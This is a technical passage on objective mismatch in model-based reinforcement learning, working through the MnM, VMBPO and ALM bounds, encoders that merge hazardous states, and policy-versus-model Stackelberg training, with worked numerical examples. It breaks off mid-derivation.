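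The theorem requires the ratio $p/q$ to be exact. It also requires every reward to be positive, because zero and negative numbers have no finite logarithm. If a task has such rewards, a constant must first be added to all of its rewards, and the size of that constant affects the bound. Adding 10 to both returns in the example makes them 11 and 14. The real dynamics then give a bound of 12.41, or 2.41 after subtracting the 10, which is better than the original bound of 2. But a penalty on the log scale lowers the bound by a percentage of its value before the 10 is subtracted. A modelling error that lowers the bound by 5% therefore lowers it by 0.1 when the bound is 2 and by 0.62 when it is 12.41.

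The average over stopping steps makes the bound loose even when the model is perfect. Suppose the reward in a deterministic task is 0.001 per step until the agent reaches a goal and 10 per step afterward. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a goal 18 steps away, the real return is 15.0 and the bound is 0.04. Tilting cannot tighten the bound here, because each action has only one possible outcome and giving probability to any other makes the penalty infinite.

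This looseness can also make the bound rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose $\gamma$ is close to 1, and one policy earns 2.2 at every step while another alternates between 1 and 4. The second policy is better because it averages 2.5 per step. But in a perfect model the bound corresponds to 2.2 per step for the first and 2 for the second, so an agent that switches from the second policy to the first raises the bound and lowers its return. Improving the bound raises only the guaranteed minimum for real return, so Wei and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it guarantees improving the agent's performance. A model update can raise this minimum but cannot change the real return, which depends only on the policy.

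### The tilted model

The best model in the one-step example follows a simple rule. It multiplies the real probability of each outcome by the outcome's return and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p^\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p^\pi(\tau')\,R(\tau')}.$$

Here the products $0.5\times1$ and $0.5\times4$ normalise to 0.2 and 0.8. These probabilities make the weighted return $(p/q)R$ equal 2.5 for every outcome, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality. For any other model, the gap between the bound and $\log J_r(\pi,p)$ is the KL divergence from that model to $q^*$. The same distribution appears in DAM, a method described by Wei and colleagues that does not use a variational bound. DAM estimates real return by reweighting modelled trajectories, and the model that minimises the variance of this estimate is also proportional to $pR$.

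Eysenbach and colleagues state this optimum for their per-step bound, but the proof in their appendix is for a variant that replaces the fixed step weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ with learned ones. The best weight for each step is proportional to the discounted reward received at that step. In the task with the distant goal, nearly all the weight would move to the steps at the goal. If the weights can differ between trajectories and the model can take any form, the variant's maximum equals the log of real return, so a policy that maximises the variant also maximises real return.

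Reaching that maximum can require a model with memory. For example, the next outcome might be worth 1 or 4. If a run has already collected 100, the total becomes 101 or 104, and $q^*$ gives the better outcome a probability of 0.51. If the run has collected nothing, $q^*$ gives it 0.80. A model that conditions only on the current state cannot produce both probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues had no algorithm for the variant and trained with the simpler bound.

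For the simpler bound, the best model follows from a result that Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, proved for a related objective. With the policy fixed, let $V(s')$ be the expected sum of adjusted rewards from state $s'$ onwards. The best model is then

$$q(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\gamma V(s')}.$$

The simpler bound's best model still favours transitions towards valuable states and needs no memory, but it is not exactly $p$ times $R$. Suppose one transition decides whether all later rewards are 1 or 4, with equal probability. At $\gamma=0.9$ this model gives the better branch a probability of 0.78, against 0.80 under the $p$ times $R$ rule. The simpler bound therefore shifts the model's probabilities in the same direction, and in problems like this one by nearly as much, but the guarantee that the bound becomes exact no longer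 holds.

The tilt can be much stronger when outcomes differ more. In the example of the robot at the gap, we now give a fall a return of 0.1 instead of 0, so that the logarithm of the return is defined. Half the jumps end in a fall, and the real return of jumping is 5.05. A model with the correct fall rate gives a bound of 1. The tilted model gives a bound of 5.05, equal to the real return, and the robot rightly prefers to walk round for a return of 8. But only one jump in a hundred ends in a fall in the tilted model, so counting falls there would suggest that jumping fits easily within a cost budget of 0.2, when its real cost is 0.5.

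### An exponentiated return bounds from above

The method for which Chow and colleagues proved their result is VMBPO, the earlier method with a shared objective. They take the probability of success to be proportional to $e^{\eta R(\tau)}$, where the temperature $\eta>0$ sets how steeply it rises with return. This is convenient, because the logarithm of $e^{\eta R}$ is just $\eta R$, which splits into rewards per step with no second use of Jensen's inequality, and the rewards may be negative. Leaving out a further term that keeps the policy near a baseline policy, the objective is

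$$\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[\eta R(\tau)+\log\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{q^\pi(\tau)}\Bigr]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}_{p^\pi}\bigl[e^{\eta R(\tau)}\bigr].$$

VMBPO's objective is a lower bound on the right-hand side, but it can still exceed $\eta$ times the real return. By Jensen's inequality again, the right-hand side is at least $\eta$ times the real return, and it is larger whenever returns vary. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore call the objective an upper bound on return, though this is true only once the model has been fully optimised. In the 1-and-4 example with $\eta=1$, the objective under the real dynamics is 2.5, which is the real return. It is 3.36 for the best model, which gives the better outcome 95% of the time, and 0.93 for a model that gives the worse outcome 90% of the time. Partway through training, the objective could therefore be above or below the real return.

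For small $\eta$, the right-hand side divided by $\eta$ is approximately the mean return plus $\eta/2$ times its variance. An agent that maximises it can therefore accept a lower mean return in exchange for higher variance. With $\eta = 1$, it would choose the gamble between 1 and 4 over a certain return of 3, because the objective values the gamble at 3.36, although its mean return is only 2.5. MnM never values the gamble above 2.5. If every run of a policy earns the same return, the variance term vanishes, which may be part of why VMBPO did well on simulated robots whose movements involve little chance.

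A negative temperature reverses the preference. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) train model-free agents on this quantity with temperatures of either sign, and find that the trajectories that count most in the update are optimistic when the temperature is positive and pessimistic when it is negative. At $-1$ the gamble scores 1.64, which is a lower bound on its mean. Changing the sign in VMBPO would make the model and policy adversaries instead of giving them a shared objective, because the variational form of this score is a minimum over models. The model would have to lower the number that the policy raises, and the value is certain to be a lower bound only when the model has finished doing so.

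Exponentials of returns are also hard to learn. On the cartpole task, Granados and Pacheco found that values fitted directly to exponentiated returns shrank almost to zero for negative temperatures and grew by orders of magnitude for positive ones, and only one of four settings led to an optimal policy. They fixed this by computing in logarithms and rescaling the gradients. Chow and colleagues saw similar instability in a version of VMBPO that learned its values without the model. With the model, the value update only adds rewards and corrections. The exponential remains in the model update, which trains the model by likelihood and weights each recorded transition by $e^{\eta r+V(s')-Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value expected before the outcome was known. Transitions that turned out better than expected therefore get more weight. In the example, the weights are 1.9 for the return of 4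 and 0.1 for the return of 1.

### Training the classifier, the model and the policy

The correction contains $p$, which the agent does not know. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier, a network that looks at a state, an action and a next state and outputs the probability $C$ that the transition is real. For each recorded state and action, it trains on the recorded next state as a real example and on one drawn from the model as a fake. The best possible classifier outputs

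$$C=\frac{p}{p+q},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{p}{q}.$$

For the tilted model in the 1-and-4 example, it would output 0.38 for the better outcome, which the model produces too often, and 0.71 for the worse. The log ratios, −0.47 and +0.92, are the corrections the bound requires.

The model learns from the same recorded states and actions. It proposes a next state and receives a score of

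$$V(s')+\log\frac{C(s,a,s')}{1-C(s,a,s')},$$

and training adjusts the model to raise the expected score. The first part favours next states from which the policy does well, and the second favours next states that the classifier takes for real. A generative adversarial network trains its generator on realism alone, and likelihood training also has no term for value. Because the score concerns one transition, the update doesn't have to pass gradients back through long simulated runs. An exact derivation would multiply $V(s')$ by $\gamma$, which makes little difference when $\gamma$ is near 1.

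The policy trains in the model on the adjusted reward instead of the original one. Any reinforcement learning algorithm will work. Eysenbach and colleagues use an actor-critic method, in which one network estimates the value of each action and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. Each round consists of generating simulated experience, updating the value estimates and the policy, updating the classifier and the model, and occasionally collecting new experience from the real environment.

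Omitting the factor $1-\gamma$ on the log-reward can break the lower bound. Eysenbach and colleagues omit it from the reward formula they give for training, although a restatement in their appendix keeps it, and the survey by Wei and colleagues also omits it. With a constant reward of 2.72, $\gamma=0.99$ and a perfect model, the sum without the factor is 100, while the log of the real return is 5.6. Scaling the rewards so that none exceeds 1 avoids the problem, because their logarithms are then never positive and omitting the factor can only lower the sum.

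The bound holds even for policies that have left the data, but the classifier must be trained on data. If the records contain no jumps, the classifier has no examples of how a real jump ends, so its output for jumps is unreliable. The coverage problem from the previous section now affects the estimate of the ratio instead of the bound itself. Eysenbach and colleagues name that estimate as the main limitation of their work, because with an imperfect classifier the objective can stop being a lower bound.

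### Tests on small grids

The objective was tested without this source of error on problems small enough for exact calculation. In a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles, the agent earned 0.001 per step and 10 at a goal, and random moves replaced half of the moves it chose. MnM solved this task faster than VMBPO and faster than Q-learning (a standard algorithm for learning action values) running on the real dynamics. Random moves go in all directions equally in the real grid, but in MnM's model they mostly led towards the goal, so the agent came across the reward sooner. The policies were evaluated on the real dynamics, so this bias in the model did not inflate the measured progress.

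That result supports the tilt more than it supports the correction. Performance dropped sharply when Eysenbach and colleagues removed the logarithm from the reward, but it hardly changed, and may have improved slightly, when they removed the correction. They also calculated the tilted model directly from the real dynamics and the learned values, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment could not do. When they reused that model for three other goals in the same grid, it did no harm on two, and on the third, Q-learning reached the goal only with the tilted model.

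The correction mattered when the model was too coarse for its task. In a deterministic 15 by 15 grid, the model had to make the same prediction for all cells in each 3 by 3 block. Some blocks contained both open cells and obstacles, so the model predicted that the agent could sometimes pass through a wall. With the correction, the policy avoided these blocks and reached the goal, whereas without it the policy headed into a wall and never arrived. Such avoidance would be desirable near a hazard that the model represents too coarsely. A step through a wall has a real probability of zero and therefore an infinite penalty, so the method depended on softening the classifier's outputs to make the penalties finite. As a result, the policy did not receive the exact penalties of the theorem.

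A three-state problem tested the difference between MnM and VMBPO. The state on the right gave slightly more reward than the one on the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time, so going left yielded a higher return overall. MnM learned to go left. VMBPO went right, as a preference for variance would predict, and got a lower and more variable return.

"Mismatched No More" plots the MnM and VMBPO objectives against the log of the real return during training in a gridworld. The MnM objective stayed below the log return throughout, while the VMBPO objective rose above it. The MnM curve comes from the variant with learned weights on the steps, combined with a model that has no memory, so a gap between the curve and the log return was expected. The plot agrees with the theory for that variant but doesn't test the simpler bound, which is supported by its proof.

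### Dropping the correction at scale

For tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling simulated robots, Eysenbach and colleagues used a variant called MnM-approx. Its policy maximises the original reward, without the logarithm or the correction, while its model keeps the two-part score. In a preliminary test on opening a drawer, including the correction had made performance clearly worse. They explain that the correction discourages exploration. An agent that collects its own data needs to visit places where its model is wrong, and some exploration methods reward it for doing so, but the correction penalises it. When the data is fixed, the agent cannot explore, and other researchers have found similar penalties essential.

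This trade-off is different for an agent that must respect a cost budget, because the model is most likely to fail to predict a hazard in the places where it is wrong. Removing the penalty sends the agent towards those places during training.

The change also removes the guarantee. The policy now maximises the return in a tilted model, which was 3.4 in the example where the real return was 2.5. The overstatement may grow, because the value in the model's score is now a sum of ordinary rewards instead of logarithms. If the model optimised that score exactly, it would multiply real probabilities by $e^V$, much as VMBPO does, giving the better outcome a probability of 95% and raising the predicted return to 3.86. MnM-approx performed about as well as a leading likelihood-trained method on locomotion and better on harder manipulation tasks, but those results reflect the new way of training the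 model and do not test the bound.

The theorem holds for any model and policy, so one could restore the logarithm and the correction after training and compute the bound for the finished policy and model without optimising it. For the model that assigns 95% probability to the better outcome, the bound is 2.27, somewhat below the real return of 2.5. The agent would have explored freely during training, but the calculation would still require a classifier that is accurate on the transitions the final policy makes in the model.

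## Adding a learned state representation to the same objective

MnM's model predicts the complete next state, and its classifier takes the complete next state as input. That works for a grid or a simple robot, but a simulated humanoid's observation contains 376 numbers, and a camera image contains many thousands, most of them irrelevant to the next action. Methods for such tasks use an encoder, a network that compresses each observation $s$ into a short vector $z$ called a representation. A latent model then predicts the next representation instead of the next observation.

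The encoder also needs an objective. A common choice is to train it so that a second network can reconstruct the observation from $z$. Dreamer agents do this, and *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) does the same for teams of agents, building on the earlier multi-agent method MAMBA. The training objective in these methods derives from a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the recorded data, so a high value does not imply a high return. An encoder trained for reconstruction can neglect small but important details, as image models do, or produce representations that the latent model cannot predict. Objective mismatch then affects the encoder as well as the dynamics model and the policy.

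### One bound for encoder, model and policy

Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-Based RL*, extend the MnM bound to all three components. Their method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), has an encoder $e(z\mid s)$, a latent model $m(z'\mid z,a)$ and a policy $\pi(a\mid z)$ that sees only the representation. In reality, each representation comes from encoding the current observation. ALM's sampling distribution encodes only the first observation and takes the next $K$ representations from the latent model:

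$$q_K(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\,e(z_0\mid s_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{K}\pi(a_t\mid z_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{K-1}m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This describes a robot that observes the world once and then acts on what it predicts it would see, while the world still responds to its actions according to the real dynamics $p$. Because $p$ appears in both the real and the sampling distribution, it cancels from their ratio, leaving only $e/m$ for each step. ALM therefore never has to generate an observation.

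Let $Q(s,a)$ be $1-\gamma$ times the real return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_K=\mathbb{E}_{q_K}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t+\gamma^K\log Q(s_K,a_K)\Bigr],$$

$$\tilde r_t=(1-\gamma)\log r(s_t,a_t)+\log\frac{e(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})}{m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)}.$$

The theorem is that

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,e^{\mathcal{L}_K}\le J_r(\pi,p)$$

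for any encoder, latent model, policy and number of steps $K$, provided that rewards are positive and $Q$ is exact. The proof uses Jensen's inequality in the same way as the proof for MnM.

The first term of $\tilde r_t$ is the log-reward, and the second is the correction term, now measured between representations. The correction term's average is minus the KL divergence from the latent model's prediction to the encoding of the actual next observation. Training can shrink this penalty by improving the model's predictions, steering the policy away from situations the model predicts badly, or changing the encoder so that representations are easier to predict.

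The last option has a side effect when chance is involved. Suppose a robot turns a corner into a corridor that contains a shelf of glassware half the time. The encoder has two codes, and it picks the right one for the corridor 90% of the time. Nothing tells the model which corridor is coming, so its best prediction is 50% for each code. The average correction is then

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}=-0.51,$$

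which cuts the bound by 40%, leaving discounting aside. An encoder that ignores the shelf incurs no penalty. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove the general version: losses of this kind measure prediction error correctly in deterministic environments but can overstate it where chance plays a part.

Ghugare and colleagues claim that ALM becomes MnM when the encoder copies its input and $K$ goes to infinity. For the same reason, this holds only when there is no randomness. A copying encoder would make the penalty infinite whenever the model's sampled state differed from the real one.

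### How many steps to imagine

Ghugare and colleagues prove that each additional step loosens the bound or leaves it unchanged, because it replaces part of the exact value $\log Q$ with a lower bound. In the earlier task with a goal 18 steps away and $\gamma=0.9$, the real return is 15.0. With a perfect model, the bound is 7.9 for $K=1$, 2.6 for $K=3$ and 0.04 for $K=18$. At $K=0$ the bound equals the real return, but only because the formula then consists of $Q$ alone, which the agent was trying to find.

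In practice the agent learns $Q$ from data, and learned Q-functions tend to overestimate. If $Q$ is too high by a factor of 2, the computed bound is too high by a factor of $2^{\gamma^K}$. Longer rollouts reduce this error slowly. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=3$, the factor is still 1.96, and halving the weight on $\log Q$ takes 69 steps. Three-step rollouts worked best in the experiments but give little protection against a biased Q-function.

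As with MnM, a variant with learned step weights can in theory make the bound exact. The proof uses a sampling distribution that also makes high-return observations more likely. Observations in $q_K$ follow the real dynamics instead, so the ALM objective generally cannot reach that optimum in a stochastic environment.

### From the theorem to the program

For policy training, the program replaces the objective with

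$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\Bigl(\hat r(z_t,a_t)+0.1\log\frac{C_t}{1-C_t}\Bigr)+\gamma^K\hat Q(z_K,a_K),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat Q$ are learned predictors and $C_t$ is a classifier's probability that the next representation came from the encoder. The encoder and the latent model train on a similar sum with the KL divergence computed directly, since the recorded data contain the next observation. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that their practical objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

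The largest change is using the raw reward and Q-value instead of their logarithms. The plain logarithm performed much worse, possibly because it makes the values of different actions too similar. Without the logarithm, the objective is the same type as VMBPO's, which can exceed the real return. Ghugare and colleagues argue that omitting the logarithm amounts to rescaling the penalty. If one adds a large constant $a$ to every reward, $a\log(r+a)$ is approximately $r$ plus a constant. With $a=10{,}000$, they recovered the performance of the raw reward.

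This shows that a logarithm need not harm training, but the bound is still too loose to be useful. Suppose rewards are about 10 per step, so the real return is 1,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. The shift adds 1,000,000, which makes the shifted return 1,001,000. A total penalty of only 0.01 lowers this by about 1%, and subtracting the shift then leaves a bound of roughly −9,000. The same algebra also implies a weight of $a/(1-\gamma)$, or one million, on the classifier term, but the program uses 0.1.

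The theorem requires a weight of 1 on the correction when the reward is in logarithms. Ghugare and colleagues chose 0.1 because it slightly improved results, and performance was good over a range of weights. But a small weight can break the guarantee because it penalizes overoptimistic predictions too little. In the earlier gamble between returns of 1 and 4, a model that keeps the logarithm but gives the correction a weight of 0.1 can reach a value corresponding to 3.73, when the real return is 2.5.

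The remaining departures vary in importance:

| Departure | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Learned reward and Q-value, read from imagined representations | Overestimates enter the objective, which can then exceed the real return |
| Classifier in place of the exact ratio | It averages over possible next observations, so at the corner it gives a correction of 0 instead of −0.51 |
| Target encoder, a slowly updated copy used in the KL penalty | The penalty refers to an older encoder until training settles |
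| No discounting in the code for the encoder and model update | The Q-value gets about 3% too much weight at $K=3$ and $\gamma=0.99$ |
| Recorded actions in the encoder and model update | The score describes earlier behaviour instead of the current policy |
| Averaging over rollouts of 1 to $K$ steps | None, since an average of lower bounds is a lower bound |

The learned reward also lets the encoder inflate the objective. In the theorem, rewards are defined on real states, so the encoder can influence them only through the robot's actions. In the program, the encoder can also raise the objective by giving a state a representation for which $\hat r$ predicts a high reward. The losses that fit $\hat r$ and $\hat Q$ to real data do not update the encoder, so it learns to raise predicted reward without being directly trained to make the prediction accurate.

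### Which parts of the objective matter

When Ghugare and colleagues removed the KL term from the encoder's objective, performance collapsed and the encoder gave different states the same representation. On a simulated running animal, the latent model's predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps with the term but diverged after two without it. Removing the classifier term made learning less stable on some tasks. Removing the value term, which is meant to favour high-return representations, had little effect.

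Two further comparisons kept the policy's objective but changed the representation. ALM did worse when its encoder and latent model were trained for reconstruction, and much worse on high-dimensional tasks when it had no learned encoder. These results support learning predictable representations, but they are weaker evidence for training the encoder on return. Ni and colleagues tested this by removing the reward model and multi-step predictions from ALM and training the policy without a model. The simpler agent matched ALM on a four-legged robot, did better on two other tasks, and did worse on the humanoid. They conclude that most of ALM's advantage over model-free learning on these tasks comes from its representation. Wei and colleagues likewise consider ALM's latent model less specific to the task than the models of MnM and VMBPO.

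Predictability alone is not enough, because an encoder that always outputs the same vector is perfectly predictable. The target encoder helps prevent this. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, 50-dimensional representations lost many of their dimensions when gradients could pass through the prediction target, and far fewer when the target was a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Agents that predicted representations also coped better with added random noise than agents that predicted whole observations. That is useful when the noise is irrelevant, but the encoder might also ignore the shelf around the corner, which is just as unpredictable.

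Recent latent-space methods share objectives between the model and the policy in other ways. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy, encoder and latent model on one objective that includes a lower bound on total correlation, a measure of how strongly the parts of a trajectory depend on one another. This objective favours predictable behaviour but sets no minimum for return, because the bound is on total correlation. *DRILL* (2026) trains a world model to increase the return that a robot's policy achieves after learning from the model's simulated experience. Success rates rose even though pixel errors increased. Its theoretical guarantee concerns the convergence of training.

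Other recent methods keep the policy's objective separate. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) updates its encoder and latent model separately, then trains its policy on imagined returns. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) has separate losses for representation, value and policy. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) uses a variational bound to train an encoder and latent model together, but the bound concerns how well they account for observations.

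### When the encoder discards the hazard

An encoder trained for return can lose the information that predicts cost. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. Ni and colleagues give the conditions under which a representation can merge two states while still predicting rewards and its own future. Every action must lead to the same expected reward and the same distribution of next representations from both states, but their costs may differ.

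Suppose that in the corridor around the corner, running earns 5 and walking earns 3, whether or not there is a shelf. Running past the shelf breaks glass half the time, at a cost of 1, but the robot continues to the same place either way. The corridor offers the same rewards with or without the shelf, so encoding the two cases differently does not improve ALM's objective. Because the shelf appears by chance, the KL term penalises separate codes. If the robot could predict the shelf, this penalty would disappear, but separate codes would still not improve the objective.

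With merged codes, the policy must treat both corridors alike. Always running earns 5 and costs 0.25 on average. To meet a budget of 0.1, the robot can run only 40% of the time, which earns 3.8. If it could tell the corridors apart, it could always run in the empty one and run 40% of the time past the shelf, earning 4.4 at the same cost.

The merged code can also make cost predictions wrong. If one in ten recorded corridors had a shelf, a cost predictor that uses this code estimates the cost of running at 0.05, half the budget. On a route where half the corridors have shelves, the real cost is 0.25. More data from the old route would not reveal the error, since the predictor's average over those records is correct.

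The missing term is a cost-prediction loss, such as $w\,(\hat c(z,a)-c)^2$, whose gradient reaches the encoder. If the encoder gives both corridors the same code, the predicted cost of running is 0.25 in each, although the expected costs are 0 and 0.5. Separate codes reduce this error but incur the KL penalty. If only these two terms matter, the encoder keeps the corridors merged for any weight $w$ up to 8, and identifies them with 90% reliability only when $w$ reaches about 22. The records must also include running, because a robot that has only walked has recorded a cost of zero in both corridors.

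With such a loss, the representation has to predict immediate cost as well as reward and the next representation. If it predicts all three exactly, it is also sufficient to predict the total cost of any policy that acts on it, because that total is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost expected from the next representation.

Shmueli and Shperberg add a cost loss to their world model for this reason, arguing that the representation would not otherwise be trained to encode cost. Their model also reconstructs observations, which somewhat encourages the representation to retain a visible shelf. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) predicts immediate and future cost from the representation it uses for reward. Adding a cost predictor is not enough if the gradient of its loss does not reach the representation. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement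 Learning* (2026) blocks that gradient before it reaches the shared representation. In the corridor example, such a predictor would learn the average cost of the merged code and leave the code unchanged.

ALM's bound on return still holds after adding a cost loss, because the theorem holds for any encoder, but the loss can make the bound looser. At the corner, a code that identifies the shelf with 90% reliability lowers the bound by 40%, even though the robot's real return need not fall.

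## Deciding whether the policy or the model moves first

MnM and ALM give the model and the policy one objective. The alternative is to give each its own objective and treat training as a game between them. The model can then use ordinary likelihood training, but no single objective rises with every update, and the result can depend on whether the model or the policy moves first and how far it moves.

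### What an equilibrium guarantees

In the game of Rajeswaran and colleagues, the policy and the model solve

$$\max_{\pi}\,J_r(\pi,q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{q}\,\ell(q,\pi),$$

$$\ell(q,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim(\pi,p)}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The average in $\ell$ is over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the real environment, so lowering $\ell$ means training the model by maximum likelihood on the policy's own transitions. The policy affects the model's objective only through the data it collects.

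A Nash equilibrium is a pair from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The theorem also covers pairs that come close. Suppose the model's loss is at most $\epsilon_M$ at every time step, and no other policy's return in the model exceeds that of $\pi$ by more than $\epsilon_\pi$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\pi^*$ is the best policy in reality, then

$$J_r(\pi^*,p)-J_r(\pi,p)\;\le\;\epsilon_\pi+\frac{2\gamma\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}\bigl(d^{\,p}_{\pi^*},d^{\,q}_{\pi^*}\bigr),$$

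where $d^{\,p}_{\pi^*}$ and $d^{\,q}_{\pi^*}$ are the discounted shares of visits of $\pi^*$ in reality and in the model. The proof splits the shortfall into three differences:

$$\bigl[J_r(\pi^*,p)-J_r(\pi^*,q)\bigr]+\bigl[J_r(\pi^*,q)-J_r(\pi,q)\bigr]+\bigl[J_r(\pi,q)-J_r(\pi,p)\bigr].$$

The middle difference is at most $\epsilon_\pi$, the amount by which policy training falls short of the best policy in the model. More computation reduces this shortfall. The last difference is the model's error about the policy that collected its data. More data and a larger model reduce this error, but it grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the theorem guarantees nothing even if $\epsilon_M$ is as small as 0.0001.

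The remaining difference gives the coverage term. The model trains on the current policy's data, but this term depends on how well it simulates the best policy, which may visit other states. In the earlier example, 10% of real jumps end in a fall but the model predicts 90%, so the robot always walks round, for a return of 8. This is an equilibrium with $\epsilon_M=\epsilon_\pi=0$, because the model is exact about walking and walking is the best policy in the model. Jumping would earn 9 in reality but earns only 1 in the model. The three differences are therefore 8, −7 and 0, which add up to the real shortfall of 1. The theorem replaces the −7 with zero, so it guarantees only that the shortfall is at most 8, even if we use the exact difference instead of the coverage term.

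Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest starting runs from a wide range of states, for example by following an exploratory policy for a few steps. This makes the data cover more policies, although exploring in the real environment can incur costs. The proof also works with any comparison policy in place of $\pi^*$. If the designers have recordings of an existing controller, they can estimate its real return and its return in the model, and use these to bound how far the new policy falls short of that controller.

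### Why simultaneous updates are slow or unstable

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is for both players to take a small gradient step at the same time:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\pi_k+\alpha\nabla_\pi J_r(\pi_k,q_k),\qquad q_{k+1}=q_k-\beta\nabla_q\,\ell(q_k,\pi_k).$$

Each gradient is computed as if the other player were fixed, although both are changing, so stable training can require very small steps. The method also wastes real data, because it makes only one small policy improvement per batch when the updated model could have supported several.

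If each player instead computes its full best response to the other's last move, both can change so much that neither response fits the new situation. Suppose the robot retrains its model from scratch on its latest runs only, half of real jumps end in a fall, and a model with no data on jumps predicts a fall rate of 10%. The training then repeats a cycle of four rounds:

| Round | Policy | Fall rate for jumps in the model |
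|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jumps | 10% |
| 2 | Jumps | 50% |
| 3 | Walks round | 50% |
| 4 | Walks round | 10% |

Each policy is the best response to the model in the row above, and each model fits the data of the policy in the row above. Round 4 leads back to round 1. The robot jumps in half the rounds and averages 0.25 falls per run, more than its budget of 0.2. A policy of walking round and a model that predicts falls in 50% of jumps are in equilibrium, but retraining moves the model away from that prediction because the loss on walking data is the same whatever the model predicts for jumps.

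Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, describe cycling under simultaneous gradient steps in generative adversarial networks. The robot's cycle would stop if it kept its old records of jumps, or if it reduced its jumping gradually so that some jumps remained in the latest data while the policy adjusted. The first change slows the model, and the second slows the policy.

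### Policy as leader and model as leader

A Stackelberg game builds this asymmetry into the problem. The leader chooses first, anticipating that the follower will give its best response. In practice, the leader takes small steps and the follower trains almost to completion after each one. With the policy as leader, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,q^\pi),\qquad q^\pi=\arg\min_q\ell(q,\pi),$$

and Rajeswaran and colleagues approximate it by the updates

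$$q_{k+1}\approx\arg\min_q\ell(q,\pi_k),\qquad \pi_{k+1}=\pi_k+\alpha\nabla_\pi J_r(\pi_k,q_{k+1}).$$

With the model as leader, the problem is

$$\min_q\ell(q,\pi^q),\qquad \pi^q=\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi,q),$$

with the updates

$$\pi_{k+1}\approx\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi,q_k),\qquad q_{k+1}=q_k-\beta\nabla_q\,\ell(q_k,\pi_{k+1}).$$

The model-led program replaces its small gradient step with a brief round of training on all data collected so far. Old records then limit how far new ones can move the model. The settings that Rajeswaran and colleagues used show how different the two programs are:

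| Setting | Policy leads | Model leads |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates per round | 4 | 25 |
| New real steps per round | Up to 1,000 | Up to 3,000 |
| Records kept | Latest 2,500 steps | All |
| Passes over the data per round | 100 | 10 |

Letting the policy lead suits environments whose dynamics drift, because the model soon discards outdated data. Letting the model lead suits changing tasks, because the model is trained on data from many policies, including poor early ones, and so is accurate over a wider range of states. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested both cases on a simulated robot arm. The policy-led program recovered faster when they changed the length of the arm's forearm partway through training, while the model-led program recovered faster when they moved the arm's targets to another region. They tested only one task, but the result follows from how each program treats old data.

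Murphy notes that the model-led method reaches the best policy if the model converges to the real dynamics, or to a model with equivalent values. Convergence requires a powerful enough model and a policy that explores widely, so the coverage problem remains.

For a task with a cost limit, the first real runs matter too. If the robot starts with model A, which predicts that 10% of jumps end in a fall, a model-led program trains the policy fully in that model before trying it. The robot then jumps on every run and falls on half of them. A policy-led program that starts by jumping on 10% of runs has an expected cost of 0.05 per run. Given enough runs, its model learns the real fall rate before the policy changes much, and the next policy update reduces the jumping. But once the robot stops jumping, a short memory eventually discards every record of a fall, and the model may return to its optimistic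 prediction. Keeping accident records while discarding other old data would be safer, unless the hazard has changed.

Solving the policy-led problem exactly would give a stronger guarantee than the equilibrium theorem, because it evaluates each policy in a model refitted to that policy's own data. In the example with a real fall rate of 10%, a model refitted to jumps would predict a return of 9 for jumping, so walking round could not be the solution. If every policy's refitted model has a loss of at most $\epsilon_M$, splitting the shortfall in the same way leaves $\epsilon_\pi$ and two model-error terms, but no coverage term. However, an agent can refit the model to a policy's data only after running that policy, and small steps from a policy that never jumps don't produce the data on jumps that the refit needs.

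### The leader's total gradient

The updates above also leave out part of the leader's gradient. Let the leader choose $\theta$ to maximise $F(\theta,\phi)$, and let the follower choose $\phi$ to minimise $G(\theta,\phi)$. The follower's best response $\phi^*(\theta)$ satisfies

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial\phi}\bigl(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\bigr)=0$$

for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

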